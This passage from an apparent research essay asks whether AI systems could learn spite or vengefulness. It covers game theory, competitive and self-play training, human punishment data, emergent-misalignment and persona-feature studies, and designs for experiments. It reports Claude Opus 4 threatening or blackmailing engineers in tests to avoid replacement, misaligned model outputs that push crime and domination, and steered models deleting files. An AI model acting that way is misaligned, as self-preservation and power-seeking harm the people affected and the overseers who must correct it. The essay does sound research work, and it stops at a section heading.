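Agents might learn each other's preferences by playing together repeatedly. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite theoretical results that this can happen under certain conditions, but acknowledge that players often have reason to send misleading signals. They also identify two weaknesses in the older models. First, a firm that commits to producing 1/3 whatever its rival's preferences doesn't retreat, so its rival gains nothing from being spiteful. Second, a mutant could use what biologists and economists call a secret handshake, behaving like everyone else towards ordinary firms but recognising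 other mutants and restricting production with them. Two such mutants producing 1/4 each would earn 0.125 apiece, so they would displace the spiteful population.

DiGiovanni and colleagues answer both points by adding a penalty for complexity. An agent that uses a secret handshake needs a more complicated strategy than its competitors, so the penalty can cancel its advantage. In a single game, an agent with a simple fixed action then wins, and spite disappears. But across many games, an agent with fixed actions needs a separate rule for each, while an agent that maximises one utility function can use it in all of them. In the researchers' numerical experiments, a large enough penalty on game-specific rules brought back altruistic and spiteful preferences.

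A general-purpose AI that trains on thousands of tasks looks more like the agent that plays many games. But it may also have billions of parameters available for special rules, and nobody has measured the size of the penalty in a real neural network. The result makes spite possible again in theory, but it does not show that training would favour it.

### Threats that nobody tests

An agent could also come to punish others harshly without ever benefiting from the harshness. Suppose two agents play 100 rounds in which each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

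One way to discourage cheating is to cheat back for two rounds and then forgive. Another, which game theorists call grim trigger, is to cheat back forever. Two rounds are enough to deter cheating, since a cheater gains 2 points at once and then loses 4. If both agents have learned this, they cooperate throughout and score 300 each, whichever punishment they would have used, so training creates no pressure to replace grim trigger with the milder rule.

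After release, one agent cheats by mistake in round 10. Not counting that round, each agent loses 4 points under the forgiving rule and 180 under grim trigger (2 in each of the remaining 90 rounds).

Macé and colleagues offer this as a toy example, and it doesn't explain how training would produce grim trigger. Agents cheat often early in training, before they have learned that cheating leaves them worse off, so an agent that plays grim trigger loses a lot at that stage. The harsh rule has to survive those early losses or appear later as an untested extension of a milder one.

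Grim trigger is also only a rule of conduct. Macé and colleagues suggest that vengefulness could arise because a general wish to hurt cheats may be simpler to learn than how to work out the most useful punishment in each case. Human revenge may be an example. Deterrence is a likely reason vengefulness evolved, but people take revenge in laboratory games even when they know they won't meet the other player again. When choosing a punishment, they pay more attention to how well it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one.

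Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish those who cheat. They regard vengefulness as a "crude instrument" for this and think carefully calibrated punishments would probably work better. But training would have to reward the calibration, which it can't do if the punishments never take place.

### Why ranking answers isn't the same

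Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution gave humans vengefulness, aggression and spitefulness towards outsiders, and that competitive training could produce the same traits in AI systems. They say this might happen if developers select systems by their performance relative to others, or give them directly opposed objectives, such as control of a limited resource.

Most training of language models seems at first to meet the condition about relative performance. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares them. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such comparisons as typical. In one version, the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other answers from the reward for each answer. This is Schaffer's formula, with the same weight of −1/(n − 1) on each competitor.

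Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and three are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. For each correct answer, the average reward of the other seven is 2/7, and subtracting that from 1 gives an adjusted score of 5/7, or about 0.71. If the other seven had all been wrong, its score would have been 1.

But the model can't make its other answers fail, because it writes each one separately and nothing in one answer affects the reward for another. Whatever average the algorithm subtracts, the model can improve its expected score only by writing better answers. The algorithm subtracts the average to reduce random noise in the updates, and Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't bias the updates as long as the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the actions in the answer itself. All eight answers also update the same model, so training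 has no separate rival to eliminate.

This protection would disappear if the attempts could interfere with one another. For instance, if eight coding agents worked in one shared folder and the algorithm compared their results, an agent could raise its relative score by deleting another's files.

### Language models that play against themselves

Games give players the opposed objectives that Hammond and colleagues describe. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A single model played both sides. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1, so the games were zero-sum (one side's gain was always the other's loss).

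The training was meant to teach reasoning. After 400 steps, one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had improved its average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, gained only 2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues extended the method to 29 families of games, with 336 variants. Three families came from SPIRAL, and a language model wrote the other 26. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average over 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own games then raised it to 64.9, so most of the improvement came from imitation rather than competition. But the benefit grew with the number of game families, which gives developers a reason to use more zero-sum games.

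Those tests measure reasoning and say nothing about how the models treat others. There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that such training selects for spite. In a zero-sum game, the other side's payoff is the negative of one's own, so the utility of a spiteful player is

u = own payoff − λ × (−own payoff) = (1 + λ) × own payoff.

For any λ above −1, this is highest when the player's own payoff is highest, so selfish, spiteful and moderately kind players all prefer the same moves. Macé and colleagues are right that minimising the opponent's reward is a perfect proxy for winning in these games, but maximising one's own reward is just as good a proxy. Zero-sum training therefore leaves λ undetermined, and the model's behaviour in other settings depends on which of these two goals it happened to learn.

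The way these algorithms learn also weakens the commitment effect. In the set-up that Li and colleagues describe, the model plays against a copy of itself, and each update treats the copy's strategy as a fixed part of the environment, so the model gets no credit for making future opponents more timid. In the quantity game, a firm that took its rival's output of 1/3 as fixed would produce 1/3 itself, as a selfish firm does. A model could still benefit from a tough reputation within one long game if its opponent had time to notice and respond.

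The negotiation game deserves more attention than the other two because a model could learn from it to treat ordinary bargaining as a contest. In Li and colleagues' version, the players value the resources differently, so a trade could leave both better off by their own standards. But one player wins and the other loses, or they draw, and a trade that benefits both equally brings neither closer to winning.

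Many methods called self-play don't involve rivals of this kind. *SPADE* (2026) includes an overview of methods in which a model invents problems and then tries to solve them. In one of these, the problem-setter is rewarded most for problems that the solver gets right some of the time, so it gains nothing from defeating the solver completely.

Training in games that aren't zero-sum is more informative, because a selfish player and a spiteful player can want different things there. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with social dilemmas, where each player gains by taking more but all do better if they hold back. Standard reinforcement learning consistently made the models greedy, across several model families. This is no sign of spite, since one would expect greed from agents that care only about their own reward. Models trained with a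 different algorithm, Advantage Alignment, learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish those who took advantage of them, and they held up even against opponents trained to exploit them. The training produced this punishment by design, and the experiment leaves open whether the models would punish in proportion in new situations.

### Competing for customers and survival

Companies also have reason to train models to win customers from their competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between the two, and the researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's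 comments. Another language model then checked the new messages for harmful content, and the table gives the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
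| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, the largest being a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media. That amounts to about three more posts in every hundred, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Still, harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

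The experiment shows that training a model to win over an audience can make it less honest. It provides little evidence about spite, because a model could not damage the competing message and could beat it only by pleasing the audience. The closest thing to hostility was in the election material, where a trained model attacked "the radical progressive left", but a candidate who only wanted votes would also have reason to write that.

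Competition may also continue after training, as companies copy the AI agents that make money and drop the others. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, put 20 agents into a market for answers to arithmetic problems. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent ran out of money, the researchers replaced it with a new one, which got a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. They repeated this for 25 rounds.

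When the market fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged for the length of answers and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, so selection for brevity reduced accuracy even though the market never rewarded wrong answers. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so none of them could have planned the change.

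Spite could spread in the same way if it tended to accompany something that markets reward, such as tough bargaining. No one knows whether it does, and Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't have shown such a link because their agents never interacted.

In an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, agents did interact. They played a game of giving over ten generations, and only the more successful half of each generation survived. Although this is relative selection, cooperation still increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while it decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues caution that such changes may come from how the models rewrite strategies for the next generation, not from selection. Even so, the result suggests that a model's existing dispositions can matter as much as selection pressure.

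None of these experiments compares agents trained for a high score with otherwise identical agents trained to outscore their rivals. Hammond and colleagues consider it a largely open question whether the second group would be more prone to conflict. To test for spite in particular, researchers would then have to move both groups to a setting without rankings and see which agents still gave up reward to hurt the others.

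## Can a model learn these motives from human text and human feedback?

Before a language model competes with anything, it is pretrained to predict text that is full of people hurting each other on purpose, including divorce proceedings, comment threads, revenge tragedies and advice on taking revenge on a landlord. A model could pick up hostility from this text even if it was never rewarded for being hostile. After pretraining, people write sample conversations for the model and choose between its answers, so their habits and tastes also shape it.

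### How spiteful people are

Economists have estimated people's spite weights from games played for money. In the ultimatum game, a responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8, so if spite is the reason, the responder's λ must be above 0.25. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, fitted a distribution of these weights to experimental results. In the best-fitting version, about a fifth of players had a λ of around 0.9, about half had a λ of around 0.2, and the rest were altruistic.

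On those figures most people are at least mildly spiteful, but the ultimatum game can't easily separate spite from revenge. The offers people reject are mostly ones they find unfair, and someone who bears strangers no ill will may still want to hurt a stranger who has insulted them. Levine's model allows for this by lowering the weight a player puts on the opponent's payoff when the opponent seems spiteful.

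Some of the harm people pay to inflict is harder to explain as a response to unfairness. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment in 16 cities. Players in groups of four each decided how much to pay into a common pot that benefited the whole group, and could then give up 1 token to make another player lose 3. Players everywhere punished those who had paid in little. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, they also spent a good deal punishing people who had paid in as much as they had or more, but this was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Revenge may explain part of it, since punished players could guess that a generous contributor had punished them.

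Deterrence may be among the least influential of the immediate causes of revenge, according to a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) that Macé and colleagues quote. People take revenge even on strangers they won't meet again. They do cite deterrence when asked to justify themselves, but there is evidence that they make up this reason afterwards. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection.

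Macé and colleagues place hostility to outsiders between general spite, which is rare in people, and the wish to punish wrongdoers, which is widespread. A model that copied people faithfully would therefore be harmless to most of those it dealt with and vindictive towards a few. However, the training text isn't a fair sample of human conduct, because novelists and journalists write far more about feuds than about the many times someone let a matter drop.

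### Copying people who retaliate

The simplest way to learn retaliation is to imitate it. Suppose a company trains the purchasing system on 1,000 transcripts in which a supplier has broken an agreement. In 200 of them, the human buyer retaliates at a loss to the company. Training on transcripts penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the buyer did. If the model predicts retaliation with probability p, its average penalty is

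−0.2 ln p − 0.8 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.2. At that value the penalty is 0.50, and a more forgiving model with p = 0.01 would have a penalty of 0.93. Training therefore pushes the model to retaliate about as often as the buyers did.

The model may retaliate because it learned that buyers in this kind of transcript do so one time in five, or because it learned to want suppliers to suffer when they break their word. Both explanations fit the data, and they predict different behavior only in situations that the transcripts don't cover. Macé and colleagues claim only that a spiteful objective could be a good proxy for this kind of training score.

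A model can also learn to act as if it were spiteful from people who aren't. Human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict with the other side's, which psychologists call the fixed-pie error, and so they turn down trades that would have benefited both sides. A model that imitated them would turn down the same trades, and it might learn the rule "what is good for the other side is bad for me" without learning that the rule is mistaken. Macé and colleagues list concern for honour and status as another human habit that could have this effect.

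### Learning from people's ratings

Ratings work differently, and they can exaggerate a taste where imitation only reproduces it. In the usual method, developers first train a second model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Raters might compare two replies to a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit. Both explain how to recover the money, but one also suggests a way to humiliate the landlord in front of his neighbours. If 60% of raters choose the harsher reply, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

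Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Training that reaches the optimum multiplies the original odds of the harsher reply by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that wrote the two replies equally often before training would write the harsher one 98% of the time afterward, although four in ten raters disliked it.

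By the same arithmetic, if only 40% of raters had preferred the harsher reply, training would have almost eliminated it. Companies that ask raters to reward considerate answers push the share who prefer the harsher reply below half, at least for obvious cruelty. Harshness that looks like justice is more worrying, because raters may prefer it too and the company's guidelines may not mention it. A model trained to be harsh in this way would accurately reflect what people want.

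Macé and colleagues argue this without offering an experiment on either imitation or ratings, and there seems to be no published test of whether raters' ordinary desire to punish makes a model more punitive. Researchers could test this fairly easily by having people rate replies about wrongdoers, training a model on the ratings, and checking how harsh it became towards wrongdoers of a different kind.

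### Taking on a whole character

A model could also develop spite without anyone demonstrating or rewarding it. A character in a novel who knowingly sells bad medicine will probably also lie to his customers, and may despise them. If training rewards a model for one of these traits, the model may take on the whole persona.

The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes the persona from the model that produces it. One model can contain many personas, and the same persona can appear in several models.

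The best evidence that models acquire traits together is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with security holes and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained only on wrong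 advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the effect in four open-weight models. They trained each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. The table gives the share of the 240 replies that another language model judged both coherent and misaligned.

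| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

As a control, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model on good answers in each of the same fields. None of those twelve copies gave misaligned replies more than 0.42% of the time (one reply in 240). The harm in the training answers must therefore have caused the misalignment, not the extra training or the subject.

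### Hostility or a wish for power?

Misaligned answers need not be spiteful. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes anything illegal or unethical. Suggesting a bank robbery qualifies, although the model expressed no interest in whether the bank's customers suffered. Bad health advice could come from malice, carelessness, or the model's learned habit of giving wrong answers.

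Many of the more striking answers are about power. Wang and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Vetter and colleagues traced the behaviour to particular patterns of activity inside the models and found that most of these patterns involve pursuing power and control, with ethics as an obstacle. Gemma 2 wrote "One world, one people, all worshipping me" when they strengthened one such pattern.

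Gemma 3 showed the clearest hostility. One pattern in the model responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Strengthening this pattern made the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans in cynical language. These answers resemble sadism more than the others do, although the model sometimes added that its suggestions were hypothetical.

Vengefulness would be hard to find with these questions. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts on matters such as health, boredom, dangerous hobbies and what the model would do as ruler of the world. None of their categories involves a wrong done to the model, and none lets the model accept a loss in order to harm someone else. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that bad traits occur together, but much weaker evidence that spite is one of those traits.

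### Where the bad characters come from

Both teams examined the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break it into many features that each tend to respond to one recognisable kind of text. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad answers. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment, which they call the toxic persona, normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned copies made them behave better. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

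To test whether strengthening any feature would have this effect, Vetter and colleagues strengthened 50 random features in each of three models. The highest misalignment rate each random feature produced averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features selected for their meaning. Most of the selected features also had little effect, but the strongest, the "evil assistant" feature in Gemma 3, produced a rate of 62%. In the experiment, no amount of bad advice had raised the rate above 35%.

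Reinforcement learning can bring out these characters too. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned even though the reward was a single number that did not describe an evil character. They suggest that training drew on something the model already represented. Some of the trained models named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

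If the characters come from pretraining, it should be possible to find the text that models learned them from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that activated the harmful features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. But further training on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did have a clear effect. Wang and colleagues also got only limited misalignment from human-written data, in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned.

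A model may learn only what villains do from a story about a villain, but learn to answer like one from a villainous assistant's answers. This would explain why the question-and-answer form matters, though Vetter and colleagues think the phrasing of machine-written text could also be responsible. Either way, the result is evidence against the worry that adding some crime fiction to the training data would make an assistant act like a criminal. It does not rule out pretraining as a source of these motives, because pretraining involves far more text and probably created the features.

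The change can also be easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the model had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They caution that this may not hold for other kinds of misalignment.

More realistic training has produced subtler results. Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real programming problems. The models scored 0% on the main test of misalignment but became more deceptive. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did find emergent misalignment under realistic conditions. Standard safety training made their model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The problem went away once documents in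 the training data had broken the association between cheating on tasks and being bad. A remedy called inoculation prompting is based on the same idea. What a model learns from cheating thus seems to depend partly on what it has already learned about the kind of person who cheats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the persona account has limits. Very capable systems might develop characters unlike any human's, and heavy reinforcement learning might shape their conduct more than anything they learned from text. The center describes its work on personas as a bit of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

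### Stories about AI

A model that works as an AI assistant may be especially influenced by how AI systems behave in its training text, and many of them behave badly. If a model learns from such text that AIs become hostile to people and then becomes hostile itself, researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the text about AI. One model saw ordinary web text. Another saw web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more saw the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing high-stakes decisions behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Each model then chose between a good and a bad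 action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often each chose the bad action.

| Text about AI | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. The bad examples had little effect. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so a score of 51% could also come from a model with no inclination either way.

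All the models then went through the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with the extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what a simple theory of self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding the bad examples only near the end of pretraining did produce a lasting increase in bad choices. Good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

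None of the scenarios tests for spite. Tice and colleagues designed each bad option to be useful for a wide range of goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, an AI can secretly make its successor loyal to its own values. The experiment therefore concerns power-seeking, as does much of the fiction that people worry about. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills astronauts who get in its way. Hateful machines are less common, but in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a computer keeps the last five humans alive to torture them.

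In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Anthropic, quoted by Euronews (2026), traced this to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that the tests used fictional dilemmas and that models from across the industry sometimes took such actions, including blackmail.

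Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude Why*, attributes the behaviour mostly to the pretrained model and to later training that failed to correct it. That training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools. When researchers ran a smaller version of it on a smaller model, the rate of bad behaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. This result fits Anthropic's explanation but doesn't show which text was responsible. A model could also learn blackmail from stories about people. And blackmail to avoid replacement is a means to an end, so even if Anthropic is right, Claude learned self-preservation from these stories rather than hatred.

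### Models see less malice than people do

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that a language model mentioned hostile motives less often than people did, which one might not expect if models simply absorbed human hostility. They used a story from an earlier study in which an employee of an insurance company learns that colleagues have misled customers. He either keeps quiet or reports it to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In the earlier study, 201 people wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the version of the story, 8.5% to 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, mentioned such a wish in 0% to 1% of its answers.

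The researchers then added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, and 55% to 93% of the model's answers included a hostile motive. When they instead added an equally long sentence about moving an armchair, the figure stayed between 0% and 7%, so the grudge caused the increase rather than the extra detail.

The model might have detected malice all along and learned from human feedback not to mention it. To test this, Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then gave the model a similar story about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud and asked it to rate the doctor's motives. They put the probe's reading and the model's rating on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state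 the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite one.

When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the probe's reading for intent to harm was 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02. When he went to the authorities, the figures were 0.16 and 0.01. Neither difference between reading and rating was statistically distinguishable from zero. The probe could detect malice, since its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story was explicit that the doctor wanted to harm his colleague. So the model doesn't appear to represent a suspicion that its ratings leave out. Its praise, however, was stronger than the probe's reading. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic, the model rated his sense of duty at 1.18, while the probe's reading was 0.69.

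The probe can miss anything the model represents in a more complicated form, and Wu and Shi applied it to only one fairly small model. But they found the same charitable pattern in the ratings of nine other models, including four recent versions of Claude.

All of this concerns the motives a model attributes to others. Its own dispositions could differ a great deal from its view of an imaginary doctor, just as a trusting person can be vindictive once provoked and a suspicious one may never retaliate. The two are connected in one way, though, because a vengeful agent that rarely suspects ill will has fewer targets. Wu and Shi mention that clinicians see the opposite bias, a tendency to infer hostile intent too readily, in aggressive children.

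The effect of the grudge is less reassuring, because the model readily produced revenge as an explanation once the story contained a reason for it. People's ill will also tends to need a reason, but no human participants saw the grudge sentence, so we can't tell whether the model produces revenge as an explanation more often than people would.

### Playing a character and having a motive

A language model can represent spite without being spiteful, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The model has to represent spite to predict a spiteful character's next line, and a better model will represent it better. The features that Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues found show that models have such representations and that a small amount of training can activate them. They don't show that an ordinary assistant wants to hurt people, and the very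 low rates in the control models suggest that it usually doesn't behave as if it did.

The comparison with a novelist fails when the character can act. Suppose the purchasing system takes on the persona of a resentful employee and sends false complaints about Anna to her new employer. The complaints harm her just as much if the system is only playing a part, so she cares about whether it will stop. Under Taylor's behavioural test, a preference has to persist in situations unlike the training. A part might end when the task changes or someone corrects the system, as GPT-4o's did after 120 examples of good code. If the system instead kept harming Anna across new tasks and under new instructions, even when this left it worse off, there would be little reason to say it was only playing a part.

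The evidence so far makes it plausible that a system could come to behave spitefully in this lasting way, because human text contains the motive and training can bring out characters that nobody intended. But it gives almost no indication of how likely that is. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the models answered questions and gave up nothing by being cruel, so their answers can't be used to estimate λ.

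## How could one tell spite from deterrence, role play or a means to another end?

To estimate λ, researchers need cases in which an AI system gives something up to hurt another, but several motives could explain such an act. Suppose the purchasing system and a rival company's system agree to exchange price forecasts. The purchasing system sends its forecasts and gets nothing back, so it uses part of its computing budget to delete the rival's forecasts.

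An AI that harms a rival may be spiteful towards everyone, or vengeful because the rival cheated. But it may also want to teach the rival not to cheat again (deterrence), take away an unfair gain (fairness enforcement) or weaken a competitor (power-seeking). Or it may be role-playing, because its instructions tell it to act as a ruthless trader.

The deletion alone fits all six motives, but they lead to different behaviour when one feature of the situation changes.

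| Motive | Nobody will learn of the deletion | The two will never meet again | Deletion costs more | The target didn't cheat | Persona instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite towards everyone | Continues | Continues | Stops when cost ÷ damage exceeds λ | Continues | Continues |
| Vengefulness | Continues | Continues | Stops when cost ÷ damage exceeds λ towards cheats | Stops | Continues |
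| Deterrence | Stops | Stops, unless others are watching | Stops when the cost exceeds the expected benefit | Stops | Continues |
| Fairness enforcement | Continues | Continues | Stops when the cost outweighs the wish for fairness | Continues only if the target has more than its share | Continues |
| Power-seeking | Continues | Stops if the rival no longer competes | Stops when the cost exceeds the value of the advantage | Continues if the target competes | Continues |
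| Role play | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Stops |

Some of these predictions are uncertain. Secrecy might also discourage a vengeful agent, since avengers in many stories want the villain to know who ruined him and why. Testers could let the rival find out who harmed it and why just before it shuts down for good, and tell nobody else. The message would deter nobody, but it would satisfy an agent that wanted the rival to know.

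Raising the cost of deletion does little to identify the motive, because an agent with any of these goals should delete less as the cost rises. *The Demand for Punishment* reports that people who pay to punish free riders also punish less when the price is higher. Varying the cost is useful mainly for measuring how strong a motive is.

Fairness enforcement is easy to confuse with spite, because an agent that dislikes inequality will also hurt an innocent target that has more than it does. Testers can separate the two by using a target that has less than the agent, since hurting it increases inequality. To separate spite from power-seeking, they can offer a harmless way to gain the same advantage, such as copying a rival's forecasts instead of deleting them. A power-seeker would choose whichever option meant giving up less, while a sufficiently spiteful agent would give up more to delete the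 forecasts.

A model may continue to role-play even after testers remove the persona instruction. If it reads about a betrayal between two rivals, it may continue the text as a revenge story without being told to. Testers could present the same choices as dull entries in a company's accounts and see whether the hostility disappears.

### From the table to an experiment

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr used this approach with people in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014). In each game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee sent back half of it, a quarter or nothing. The punisher could then spend up to 5 francs to reduce the trustee's payoff by 2 francs for every franc spent.

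In some games the trustee learned about the punishment, and in others he never did. He didn't know how much money he had received in total, so he couldn't work out from his final payoff whether he had lost any. In some games a computer decided how much to send back, so the trustee wasn't to blame if the amount was ungenerous. The 111 punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood the difference between open and hidden punishment.

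People paid to punish trustees in secret, but they paid more when the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues used that difference to measure deterrence. They measured retribution by comparing how much people punished in secret when trustees had chosen to keep everything and when the computer had chosen for them. When the computer had chosen, punishment could come from spite or from a dislike of inequality, and the experiment didn't separate the two.

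Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of deterrence is imperfect, because some people may have paid more for open punishment to make the trustee feel bad about it. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* instead varies whether punishers expect to find out how the punishment affected the wrongdoer, which shouldn't matter to someone who punishes purely for retribution.

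An experiment with AI agents could test every combination of the five features in the table. Two settings per feature would give 32 conditions, and each could be run many times with a fresh copy of the agent that has no memory of the other runs. If the agent still accepted a loss to hurt a poor, innocent target in secret, with no later encounter and no persona instruction, most of the alternatives to spite would be ruled out.

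However, the absence of a later encounter does not rule out deterrence. Krasnow (2016) describes how a psychological mechanism that was useful in the environments that shaped it can produce behaviour that looks irrational in unusual ones. People who punish strangers in a laboratory may be applying a habit from ordinary life, where people often meet again. An AI system trained on repeated games might likewise punish even in the last round.

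If an AI system punishes another agent in the last round only because it has overlooked that the round is the last, a clearer instruction should stop it. But it might go on punishing across many kinds of task, even after correctly saying that it will not meet the other agent again. It would then have a vengeful preference under Taylor's behavioural test, even if deterrence explains how the preference arose.

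Harm that brings no benefit isn't necessarily spite. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) identified a direction in language models' internal activity that corresponds to descriptions of pain. They pushed the activity of Qwen 2.5 models along this direction and trained some of them further. The altered models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's parameters or their own parameters in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for unaltered models. The altered models did this even when they were offered nothing in return.

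A wish to hurt others doesn't explain why a model would delete its own parameters. Tagliabue and colleagues think the change mostly disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm. A test for spite should therefore also let the agent damage its own work, or files that nobody wants. If it damages those just as readily, the problem is general destructiveness.

### Estimating λ from choices

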